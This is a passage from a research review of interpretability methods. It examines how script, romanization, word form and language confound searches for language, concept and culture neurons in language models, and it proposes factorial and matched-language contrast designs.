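The Jaccard index $J$ runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Suppose LAPE picks 500 neurons for Hindi in Devanagari and 500 for romanized Hindi, and 100 are on both lists. Then 900 neurons are on at least one list, and $J$ is 100/900, or about 0.11.

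Jaccard similarity is lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other. If the lists are equally long and their Jaccard similarity is $J$, that share is $2J/(1+J)$, which is 20% in this example. The table applies the formula to the overlaps that Verma and colleagues report.

| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Share of each list that is also on the other, if equally long |
|---|---|---|
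| Native and romanized, average in Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | 20% |
| Native and romanized, average in Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | 40% |
| Original and shuffled word order, typical | about 0.60 | 75% |
| Original and shuffled, languages with distinctive scripts | often above 0.70 | above 82% |

For single languages, the Jaccard similarity between the lists for native and romanized text was typically below 0.3, for both neurons and SAE features. Only Spanish was higher. Verma and colleagues call the lists "near-disjoint", which is fair at 0.11 but too strong at 0.3, where two lists of equal length would share 46% of their neurons. Two random lists that each contained 1% of a model's neurons would have a similarity of only 0.005, so many neurons stay on the list when the script changes.

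The overlap also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.2-1B, it peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16 for neurons but stayed low in all layers for SAE features. In Gemma-2-2B, it rose in the middle layers for both. Low overlap in the first layers is expected, because native and romanized text share no tokens in most of these languages. However, the two lists converged only partly in later layers, where they should have converged if tokenization affected only the input.

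The lists for romanized text had almost no overlap with the English list. Verma and colleagues conclude that a model does not treat romanized Hindi as a kind of English. This is weak evidence, because English lists tend to be very short. *Language Arithmetics*, which applied the same thresholds to Llama-3.1-8B, found only 61 English neurons. Even if all 61 were also on a list of 500 neurons for romanized Hindi, the Jaccard similarity would be 0.12.

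### Shuffling the words

A low overlap is hard to interpret without a comparison, so Verma and colleagues also ran the search on sentences with their words shuffled. Shuffling destroys most of the grammar but keeps the words and script. If the neurons responded mainly to sentence structure, shuffling should change the lists more than romanization does.

Shuffling the text changed them much less. The overlap between original and shuffled text was typically about 0.60, and often exceeded 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. Several languages written in Latin script had lower overlaps for SAE features, though not for neurons. This may be because languages that share a script also share many word fragments, so a feature has to rely on neighbouring words to distinguish them.

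Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, and Verma and colleagues do not explain how they divided these texts before shuffling. If they split at spaces, the sentences would have stayed almost intact, and high overlap would be expected. But Korean, Russian and Bulgarian are written with spaces, and their lists were stable too.

### Three reasons the overlap may be too low

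*The comparison languages changed too.* A neuron's LAPE depends on all the languages in the run, and each romanized run used Latin letters for every language. A neuron can therefore drop off the Hindi list even if its response to Hindi doesn't change.

A hypothetical neuron fires on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script, on 20% of tokens in any other language written in Latin letters, and on no other tokens. In the native run, it fires for Hindi, English and Spanish, and its LAPE is 0.95. In the romanized run, it fires for all eleven languages, and its LAPE rises to 2.31, close to the maximum of log 11, or 2.40, so it would probably drop off the list of language-specific neurons.

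The experiment shows signs of this effect. Verma and colleagues report a set of English neurons that LAPE selected only in the native-script run, even though romanization doesn't change English text. Those neurons must have dropped out because the text in the other languages changed. Romanizing one language at a time, with the rest in their native scripts, would avoid the problem.

*The cutoff exaggerates small changes.* A list of the top 1% includes a neuron just above the cutoff and excludes one just below it, even if their scores are nearly equal. If the scores from two runs followed a normal distribution and had a correlation of 0.9, the two lists would share about 54% of their neurons, a Jaccard similarity of 0.37. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. The list also depends on the method used.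 *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* found that LAPE and its own method each picked some neurons that the other missed.

Verma and colleagues do not report the obvious baseline, which is how far the lists agree when the search is run on two different samples of native Hindi. Shuffling is the nearest substitute, and its result of 0.60 suggests that lists change noticeably even when the words stay the same. But random error is unlikely to account for a fall to 0.11 or 0.25. A thousand sentences contain at least 20,000 tokens, enough to measure a neuron's activation share to within about 0.4 percentage points if tokens are roughly independent.

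The two romanized versions contain the same words in the same script and differ only in their diacritics, yet their lists overlapped only slightly more than the native and romanized lists did. The change of comparison languages can't explain this, since both runs used Latin letters throughout. Script is therefore only part of what changes a list. Either these neurons respond to details of spelling and tokenization much finer than script, or LAPE's lists become unstable once all the languages look alike.

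*Machine romanization can produce text that speakers wouldn't write.* Hindi speakers who type in Latin letters write "how are you?" as *aap kaise hain*, an example from *The Invisible Gap* (2026). ICU's rules convert the same question letter by letter into something like *āpa kaisē haiṁ*, with a final vowel in *āpa* that speakers don't pronounce. For Japanese, OpenSearch's *ICU transform token filter*, a documentation page for search software, shows ICU converting 東京 (Tokyo) into *dōng jīng*, the Mandarin reading, so this romanization changes the language as well as the script.

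Karne objects more generally that models rarely see romanized text, so romanization changes naturalness along with script. This is probably right about ICU's output but not about romanized Hindi in general. *The Invisible Gap* cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. Karne used Serbian instead, because it is naturally written in both Latin and Cyrillic. The same sentence in the two scripts activated largely the same SAE features, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.73. For that figure, Karne counted all features active at the last token, while Verma and colleagues counted only language-specific features, which are the most likely to depend on script.

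### Whether the models understood the romanized text

If a model can't understand romanized Hindi, we wouldn't expect its Hindi neurons to activate, and the low overlap would reflect unfamiliar input rather than script. To address this objection, Verma and colleagues gave the models eight worked examples, asked them to translate native-script and romanized sentences into English, and scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how close a translation is in meaning to a human reference.

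| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Both models translate romanized Russian nearly as well as Cyrillic, yet Verma and colleagues report that the overlap stays low, so lack of understanding can't be the whole explanation for Russian. This argument fails for Japanese and Urdu, because the models translate the romanized text very badly.

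How well a model handles romanized text also seems to matter somewhat. Llama-3-8B translates it far better than Llama-3.2-1B, which scores 0.14 on romanized Hindi, and the average overlap between Llama-3-8B's lists is more than twice as high. The two models differ in many other ways, but the pattern suggests that a model's lists converge as it learns to process both scripts.

Models still struggle when the romanization is more natural. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on real messages to a maternal health service in five Indian languages and Nepali. The models were consistently worse at judging the urgency of romanized messages than of native-script ones, by up to 24 points. They often appeared to understand a message but still failed to act on it reliably, so a good translation score doesn't prove that a model handles both scripts equally well.

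### The neurons that stay on both lists

The neurons that LAPE selects in both scripts are the best candidates for neurons that respond to a language itself. To test this, Verma and colleagues used lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax and sound system. For each neuron, they fitted simple regressions to predict each of these properties from the neuron's average activation in a language, and measured how well the regressions worked on languages left out of the fit.

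Neurons on both lists predicted all three kinds of property better than neurons on only one list, in both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, though the difference was smaller in Gemma. Each test covered only a handful of languages, so the individual scores are noisy, but the result is what one would expect if changing the script filters out neurons that respond only to spelling. By contrast, neurons that survived a shuffle predicted these properties no better than the rest.

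### Replacing a neuron's activation with its average in another language

Verma and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the output by replacing the Hindi neurons' activations with their English averages and the English neurons' activations with their Hindi averages, in all layers at once. One set contained neurons that LAPE had selected only in the native run ("native-only"), and another contained those selected in both runs ("overlap").

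They measured the effect as a ratio of perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token, so a higher value means worse prediction. A ratio of 1 means the replacement did not change perplexity.

| Language and set | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, native-only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| English, overlap | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hindi, native-only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |
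| Hindi, overlap | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, random sets of the same size gave ratios between 0.95 and 0.99. The native-only sets had much larger effects, while the overlap sets had small ones.

Verma and colleagues examined the model's output and found that it had often stopped writing Hindi and continued in fluent English. English is easier for this model to predict, so the switch lowered perplexity. The ratio of 0.31 is therefore not evidence that the model had become far better at predicting Hindi, as a ratio that low normally would be.

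This explanation works only if Verma and colleagues measured perplexity on text the model generated. On a fixed Hindi passage, a model that had shifted towards English would assign each Hindi token a lower probability, and perplexity would rise. They used the first 100 FLORES+ sentences in each language, but do not say whether they scored those sentences or the model's continuations of them. In Llama-3-8B the same replacement raised perplexity almost eightfold, which they attribute to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

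The underlying perplexities are also unusually high. Replacing native-only English neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity by 1,177 on average, a ratio of 1.50, which implies a starting value of roughly 2,400. A language model's perplexity on ordinary English prose is usually in the tens. The exact ratios therefore deserve little weight, and the generated text is better evidence that these neurons influence which language the model writes.

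Verma and colleagues draw conflicting conclusions from these results. They argue in the main text that generation depends most on neurons that withstand changes in surface form. In the appendix they conclude that neurons selected in both scripts are not causally important and that script-related neurons matter most. The romanization results for the two Llama models support the appendix's conclusion, but in Gemma-2-2B replacing the Hindi overlap set had a larger effect than replacing the native-only set.

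The claim in the main text rests mostly on the shuffling experiment. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the Hindi neurons that were still selected after shuffling, perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B rose by a factor of 2.79, compared with 1.08 for neurons selected only in the original word order. The model also began to mix scripts within words, for instance writing the name Lockwood with a Devanagari first letter and the rest in Latin letters. Although these neurons are selected even when word order changes, they seem to help keep the script consistent.

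If a confounded contrast picks up neurons like these, ablating them will visibly change the model's output. Researchers who use ablation to validate concept neurons could then mistake a large effect for confirmation that these neurons represent the concept.

### Script in a survey of 21 languages

*Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to native text in 21 languages, using up to 500 megabytes of web text and Wikipedia for each. The paper concludes that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, at the strictest cutoff of 1%, the seven non-Latin-script languages average 706 specialised neurons, while the fourteen Latin-script languages average 367.

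The difference depends on the cutoff and on Tibetan. At the 5% cutoff, the averages are almost equal, at 2,629 and 2,604. At the 1% cutoff, Tibetan has 1,492 neurons, far more than any other language. Without Tibetan, the non-Latin average falls to 575 at 1% and 2,119 at 5%. Russian has 394 neurons at the 1% cutoff, fewer than Swedish or Danish.

The choice of languages also favours this result. A neuron that fires equally on all Latin-script text, and on nothing else, responds to 14 of the 21 languages. Its LAPE is log 14, or 2.64, close to the maximum of 3.04, so it never counts as a language neuron. A neuron that responds only to Devanagari fires for Hindi alone, so its LAPE is zero and it counts as a Hindi neuron. Each non-Latin language in the survey has its own script, except that Chinese and Japanese share some characters. The counts for these languages therefore include script neurons,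 which the counts for Latin-script languages exclude.

The overlaps between languages are more informative. Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons at the strict cutoff, a Jaccard similarity of 0.52, and Dutch and Afrikaans reach 0.44. Both figures are well above the average of about 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B for a single language in two scripts, such as Hindi or Russian and its romanized form. However, both pairs are closely related and have many similar words, so script is not the only thing they share.

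### From language neurons to concept neurons

An overlap of 0.11 between Hindi lists means that models contain many neurons whose activity depends on written form, which a contrast with unequal scripts could pick up. It doesn't measure how many published concept neurons are false, because all these experiments select neurons for a language, while a search for deception neurons uses a different score for a different purpose. Estimating how often concept searches pick up script-dependent neurons would require repeating the searches with the scripts balanced and counting the neurons that drop out.

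*RomanLens* found evidence that models encode the meaning of words similarly in native and romanized text. It used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. The paper also found that the middle layers often represent a word in romanized form before the model writes it in its native script.

The risk may therefore depend on the layer. Gurgurov and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts from the same sentences romanized the way people actually write them. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the later ones, so a concept search in the late layers is more exposed to a script confound than one in the middle layers. Even in the middle layers, judging by the peak overlap of 0.3 in Llama-3.2-1B, more than half of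 a language's selected neurons would change with the script.

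## Factorial designs that separate written form from meaning

Changing only a text's script shows how much a model's activity depends on script. To test whether changing the meaning affects the activity more, or whether a concept has the same effect in both scripts, researchers use a *factorial design*, which varies two or more properties in combination.

### What crossing two properties adds

The smallest factorial design has four cells, like the earlier table of texts with and without a concept in two scripts. A property's *main effect* is its effect averaged over both values of the other property. For a single neuron, the two main effects and the interaction are:

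$$\text{concept} = b_c + \tfrac{1}{2}b_{cs} \qquad \text{script} = b_s + \tfrac{1}{2}b_{cs} \qquad \text{interaction} = b_{cs}$$

Most of the experiments below compare pairs of texts instead of scoring single ones. In these experiments, the rows and columns describe what the two texts share, and each cell shows how similar the model's activity is for the two texts.

Karne's *One Language, Two Scripts* provides the numbers for one such table. The study used 30 sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. For five Gemma 3 models, it measured the Jaccard similarity of the SAE features active at the last token:

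| | Same script | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence and its paraphrase | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Sentence and an unrelated one | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Sharing a meaning raises the overlap by 0.26 within a script and by 0.19 across scripts, a main effect of about 0.23. Sharing a script raises it by 0.07 for paraphrases and not at all for unrelated sentences, a main effect of about 0.04. The interaction is 0.07. The smaller differences are uncertain because the same-script averages include English pairs, but meaning clearly has several times the effect of script here.

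Overlap also changed with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, it rose from 0.50 to 0.65 between the two versions of the same sentence and fell from 0.42 to 0.21 between unrelated sentences in different scripts.

### Script, language, wording and meaning

In a larger study published in June 2026, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne varied four properties. The study started with 300 FLORES+ sentences from news, children's non-fiction and travel guides, each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Software converted the Serbian Cyrillic to Latin letter by letter, without losing information. Each version of a sentence also had a paraphrase and a random partner, an unrelated sentence in the same language and script and within three words of the same length, which brought the total to 3,600 texts.

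Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them. Two native speakers per language then checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and sounded natural. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest, usually by changing one to three words.

The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with SAEs of 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. The last column of the table converts each similarity into a rough count, based on the about 22 features active per text at layer 31.

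| What differs within the pair | Pair | Mean Jaccard similarity | Shared features, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

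The last two rows show the effect of meaning. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share about seven more features than two unrelated sentences do, even though they differ in script, language and wording. In the lower-middle layers, where the overlap peaks, the similarity reaches 0.57.

The design isn't fully crossed, however. It covers only four of the six combinations of language and script, because English appears only in Latin letters and Russian only in Cyrillic. It therefore can't test for an interaction between script and language, that is, whether a change of script has as large an effect in other languages as in Serbian. The ranking of script below wording also partly compares two languages, because the script result comes from Serbian and the wording result from English. The earlier study, which had paraphrases within each script, found the same ranking but a small gap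 (0.58 for a change of script, 0.54 for a paraphrase).

Reading only the last token probably raises the overlap. FLORES+ sentences normally end in a full stop, which is the same character in English, Serbian and Russian, so the last token is likely to be the same in all four variants. A shared last token removes the part of the script effect that comes from the token itself. The ranking of the four properties held when Karne averaged over all tokens, though the results then varied erratically from layer to layer.

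Karne also argues that tokenization does not explain the results, because the difference in token count between the two Serbian versions accounts for only 3% of the variation in overlap. That rules out an effect of length, but not of the tokens themselves, since nearly all of them change in every pair.

The ranking was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, but the script overlap averaged only 0.48, so about a third of the active features changed with the script. Wider SAE dictionaries also lowered all the figures for Gemma. The figures therefore depend on the model and the SAE, and the ranking of the properties is more reliable.

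The model can still represent the script when overlap is high, because the three or four features in 22 that differ are easily enough to identify it. In Llama-3.1-8B, where Gurgurov and colleagues' classifiers could identify the script in late layers, the internal states for native and romanized text also become less similar with depth. In Gemma, the script overlap drops sharply near the output.

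### Labels that fail in one script without showing it

A model has too many SAE features for people to examine by hand, so researchers have a language model read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a short label, such as "airport". Karne tested whether these labels hold when the same content appears in another language or script.

The test began with features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, so they probably respond to content. Karne took the features' labels from Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and kept only labels that describe content. A feature *misses* if it is inactive on another version of the same sentence.

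| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses divided by Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, features missed Serbian about four times as often as they missed English paraphrases. Only features active on the English original were tested, which favours English, so Karne treats this figure as an upper limit. The features missed Serbian about twice as often as they missed Russian, which was also used to select them.

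The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is cleaner because neither was used in the selection. There is no detectable difference at layer 16, but by layer 53 features fail to activate on the Cyrillic version 35% more often than on the Latin one. For example, the "airport" feature was active on a sentence about Timbuktu and its airport in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Some features showed the opposite pattern, including one labelled "diseases and conditions" that was inactive only on the Latin version. The gap was nearly the same with labels from a second language model, and it also appeared in two smaller Gemma models.

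A user could not tell this from the label "airport". The label is based on the feature's strongest examples, and if those are mostly English, it can be accurate for them but wrong about how the feature behaves on other text.

Some of the misses have a different cause. Karne inspected 60 of them by hand and found that 92% of the labels fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But in 42% of these misses, the labelled concept wasn't in the sentence. The feature had responded to something else in the English and Russian versions, so the label was incomplete before the script changed. In somewhat over half of these misses, the feature did fail to respond to its labelled concept in Serbian.

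Karne suggests that features work worst on the forms a model has seen least. English makes up 40 to 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, compared with 6 to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. An estimated 70% of Serbian web text is in Latin letters. The miss rates follow that order, but they would also do so if they merely reflected the selection on English and Russian. Only the gap between the two Serbian scripts is independent evidence for the explanation, and that is a single comparison. Nobody has tested the explanation by changing the training data.

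### The same word with two meanings

Written form can also mislead researchers who work in one language and one script. The word *bank* can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a neuron that responds to both meanings may simply be responding to the word. Interpretability researchers often conclude instead that the model has packed two unrelated concepts into one neuron, which they call superposition.

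To measure how often this happens, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, crossed word with meaning in pairs of sentences:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | *bank* the lender, twice | *bank* the lender and *bank* the riverside |
| Different word | two synonyms | two unrelated words |

The study used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of 1960s American texts in which people marked the dictionary sense of each word. Only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. The nine models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the activations of the MLP neurons at the last token of the target word. They then compared the activations for the two sentences in each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activation are proportional.

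In every model, two sentences with the same word in different senses were more alike than two with synonyms. A shared word form therefore produces more neuron overlap than a shared meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the difference as a *lexical contribution ratio*:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{meaning}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair, which shares only the word, only the meaning, both or neither. For LLaMA-2-70B, $M_{\text{word}}$ is 0.117 and $M_{\text{meaning}}$ is 0.076, a difference of 0.041. The reported ratio is 0.45, so the full range in the denominator is about 0.041 / 0.45 = 0.091.

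It would be easy to read 0.45 as "45% of the overlap comes from the word", but the word's share is larger. If a shared word adds $w$ to the similarity, a shared meaning adds $m$, and the two don't interact, the ratio is

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{w - m}{w + m}$$

It is zero when word and meaning contribute equally. For LLaMA-2-70B, $w$ is 0.066 and $m$ is 0.025, so the word accounts for nearly three quarters of the range.

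Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction below 0.04 in every model and treat it as negligible. This is reasonable for GPT-2, where similarities vary more, but in LLaMA-2-70B an interaction of 0.04 would be almost half the range of similarities. The estimate of three quarters could then be anywhere from about two thirds to nine tenths. The finding that the word matters more holds whatever the interaction is, because the numerator always equals the difference between the two main effects.

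The word's influence weakens with depth. In GPT-2 the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, and in LLaMA-2-13B from 0.91 to about 0.25. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the model adds to the word's effect, because the ratio in GPT-2's input embeddings is only 0.71. But the ratio drops to 0.63 in the second layer, so most of the evidence fits a simpler account in which information about the word enters with its token and the layers gradually replace it with information about meaning.

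This test also disadvantages models that process text from left to right. In "The bank was muddy", GPT-2 processes *bank* before any word that could reveal its sense. BERT uses the words on both sides, and its ratio falls further than GPT-2's, to 0.21, although the word still has the larger effect.

### From overlap to single neurons

The similarity scores describe a whole layer, so Ait Hou and Hwa also classified individual neurons. They defined *form detectors* as the neurons that respond most consistently and specifically to a given word. They computed Cohen's $d$ between the word's two senses and called a neuron sense-blind if $d$ was below 0.5 and sense-selective if it was above 2. In GPT-2, 67.3% of form detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

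The first figure, 67.3%, is imprecise because there are only about ten sentences per sense. With so few, a neuron that ignores the sense would still get a $d$ above 0.5 more than a quarter of the time by chance, so the figure is close to what one would see if almost all form detectors ignored the sense. Any other neurons that ignore the sense would give a similar figure, so it doesn't show that form detectors are unusual. The definition of a form detector also contributes to the figure, because a neuron that responded to only one sense of *bank* would not respond consistently to the word.

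Neurons that are individually sense-blind can still encode a word's sense as a group. In a separate test on 20 ambiguous nouns, a classifier that used only GPT-2's sense-blind neurons identified the right sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for one that used sense-selective neurons.

SAE features have the same problem. Between 18 and 36% of the features active for an ambiguous word in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M were sense-blind, and the share barely changed with a dictionary four times as large. One GPT-2 feature was sense-blind for 232 words, including *foot*, *church* and *dance*, and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". The label is wrong, but the feature is also a poor example of a form detector, because it responds to hundreds of different words.

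Ait Hou and Hwa then tried to remove the effect of the word. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation for a synonym from the average activation for the word, then found the main directions of these differences. They write that removing 20 of these directions cut the gap between shared word and shared meaning by 37 to 51%. According to their detailed results, those percentages are the fall in the ratio between the two, and the gap itself shrank by 61% in GPT-2 and 66% in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 directions reversed the gap.

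They conclude that the confound occupies a small, removable part of the model's activity, under 1% of its dimensions. However, 62 differences can span at most 62 directions, so removing 50 of them erases most of what distinguishes those words from their synonyms and would shrink the gap on those words whatever the neurons encode. A convincing test would find the directions with one set of words and measure the gap on another.

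These doubts concern the correction, but the confound itself has the same structure as a difference in script. Suppose a researcher looks for finance neurons using sentences about lenders, most of which contain *bank*, and control sentences that don't. If $p$ and $q$ are the shares of concept and control sentences with the word, and $b_w$ is a neuron's response to it, the score again includes a bias of $(p - q)\,b_w$. Matching the language and script doesn't remove this bias. Control sentences about river banks would remove it, as would the same-keyword controls of Suau and colleagues.

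### Question language and cultural context

Culture is harder to separate from language than word from meaning, because most texts about everyday life in China are in Chinese. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, crossed the two by asking the same everyday questions about two countries in two languages. One question is the age at which children start preschool. Each of six languages forms a 2×2 table with English, and each cell has 500 questions. These are Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for Chinese:

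| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

The model scores 9.5 points higher on questions about the United States, averaged over both languages, and 2.5 points higher when asked in Chinese, averaged over both countries. Neither average describes the table well, because the effect of language depends on the country. Asking in Chinese raises the score by 6 points on questions about China and lowers it by 1 on questions about the United States, an interaction of 7 points. Across eight models, asking in the local language raised scores by an average of 8.8 points on questions about China and 15.7 on questions about Indonesia, but did not help on questions about Iran.

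To explain this pattern, Ying and colleagues counted neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the five most active neurons in each layer while the model wrote its answer. For a question in language $L$, they then computed the share of these neurons, $N_L$, that were not among the most active when the same question was in English:

$$p = \frac{|N_L \setminus N_{\text{en}}|}{|N_L|}$$

This share was generally higher for questions about the country where people speak $L$, provided the model also did better in that language. Spanish was an exception. Ying and colleagues conclude that asking about a culture in its own language activates more specialised neurons, which give access to local knowledge.

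The design separates language from culture in the questions, and therefore in the scores, but not in the neurons, because the researchers recorded them on the model's answers, which differ from cell to cell. A Chinese answer about an American sports team may include a name in Latin letters, which would make its neurons more like those of the English answer and lower the share. If the model gives different answers in Chinese and English, as it may often do for questions about China, the share would rise whether or not the model used any special knowledge. For Chinese, Korean and Persian, changing the language also changes the script.

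Ying and colleagues also found that the number of neurons collected over a whole set of English questions rose with the model's score (correlation 0.95). This figure is based on seven countries, so the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.7. More varied answers would also increase the number of neurons collected. Comparing activations on identical answer tokens, or at the end of the question, would avoid most of these problems.

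Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used a simpler method. They ran LAPE on Wikipedia text in six languages to find language neurons, then on texts about six cultures, each paired with one of the languages, to find culture neurons. They then removed any language neurons from the culture set. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained, and they call these "pure" culture neurons.

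Subtracting the language list is a weak substitute for crossing language with culture, because a neuron that just misses the cutoff for that list counts as pure culture. LAPE lists also change for reasons unrelated to culture. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, shuffling the words within the same sentences replaced about a quarter of a typical list, and those neurons would also have counted as pure culture. The culture texts also include proverbs, poems and survey statements, which differ from Wikipedia in style. German texts about Iran and Persian texts about Germany would show which neurons respond to the culture rather than the language.

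### How much shared meaning remains

In all the experiments, written form accounts for a large part of the overlap between a model's responses to two texts, but the effect of meaning varies. In Karne's first study, sharing a meaning mattered about six times as much as sharing a script, whereas in LLaMA-2-70B, sharing a word mattered more than twice as much as sharing a meaning.

Much of this disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Karne's pairs share the content of a whole sentence, and the reading is taken at the end, after the model has processed all of it. Ait Hou and Hwa's synonym pairs share only the sense of one word in otherwise different sentences, and the reading is taken at that word, where its form has the most influence. The changes in form differ too, and replacing letters with their equivalents in another script disturbs a model less than replacing words, as Karne's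 results for script and wording also suggest. A concept search that reads the last token of a full sentence is closer to Karne's setting.

But Karne measured SAE features, which can be stable across scripts even when individual neurons are not. Suppose one neuron responds to football only in Latin letters, another responds to football only in Cyrillic, and both add the same vector to the residual stream. An SAE on the residual stream would find one football feature, active in both scripts. If the two sides of a contrast had different proportions of Latin and Cyrillic text, each neuron's score would still depend mostly on script.

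Counting active features also does not measure how strongly they activate. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, the middle 90% of active features had values between about 320 and 1,830. A feature with a value of 400 in Cyrillic and 1,600 in Latin script would count as shared, even though its mean difference between the scripts would be 1,200.

The same sentences could settle the question for single neurons. FLORES+ labels each sentence by topic, and 91 of Karne's 300 are about travel. Recording every MLP neuron's activations on the travel sentences and the others, in both Serbian scripts, would fill all four cells of the table for a real concept and give $b_c$, $b_s$ and $b_{cs}$ for each neuron.

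## Contrast sets matched in language and script

A factorial design measures how much script matters. A researcher who only wants to find concept neurons can use a simpler method, a *matched-language contrast set*, in which the concept and control texts share a language and script. The script effect then cancels from every neuron's mean difference, as the earlier algebra shows. Smaller differences in written form can remain, and most of the effort goes into finding and removing them.

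### Building the set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one language and script, and write both groups of texts in it.
2. Build the texts from shared templates, and fill the templates for both groups from the same lists of names, places and numbers.
3. Match the punctuation, the form of any numbers and the length in tokens, counted with the tokenizer of the model under study. If the reading is at the last token, end every text with the same one.
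4. Repeat the first three steps in other languages, including some with other scripts, and compute each neuron's mean difference separately in each language.
5. Divide the texts into two parts. Select neurons on one part and report their scores on the other.

For grammatical concepts, linguists have already produced many suitable sentence pairs. *BLiMP* (2019) contains 67 types of English sentence pair, each isolating one grammatical contrast. A program generated 1,000 pairs of each type from linguists' templates. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) describes a Chinese collection with more than 100 types and 300 pairs of each. Eight linguists took the examples from a textbook, journal articles and BLiMP, but even they struggled to find enough words that had the right grammatical features and also went together naturally.

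In step 3, it is easy to overlook whether numbers are written as digits or as words. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* compared neurons' responses to the numbers 1 to 40 in both forms. For neurons that respond most to numbers in the middle of the range, the two response curves correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons. In Qwen3-14B the correlation was 0.01. A neuron that responds to "17" may therefore not respond to "seventeen", and if the concept group contains more digits than its control group, the contrast will select neurons that respond to digits.

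Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, apply step 4 on a large scale. They used sentences in 23 languages, annotated for concepts such as number, gender and tense. For each concept in each language, they trained a separate classifier on the internal state of Llama-3-8B and found the 32 SAE features that influenced it most. Every contrast stayed within one language, so a feature could not score well just by recognising the language. Up to half of the top features for a concept were shared across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. However, they summed activations over all the tokens in a sentence. Longer sentences give larger totals and are more likely to contain a given feature such as a plural noun, so length needs particular care with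 this method.

In step 5, a text and its translations belong in the same part, and so do all texts from one template. Otherwise the second part repeats the peculiarities of the first, and the scores will look better than they should.

### An example in English and Chinese

Suppose the concept is deception. An invented set might start with these four texts:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Tom saw the dog break the cup. Tom told Anna that the cat broke it. | 小王看见狗打碎了杯子。小王告诉小李，是猫打碎的。 |
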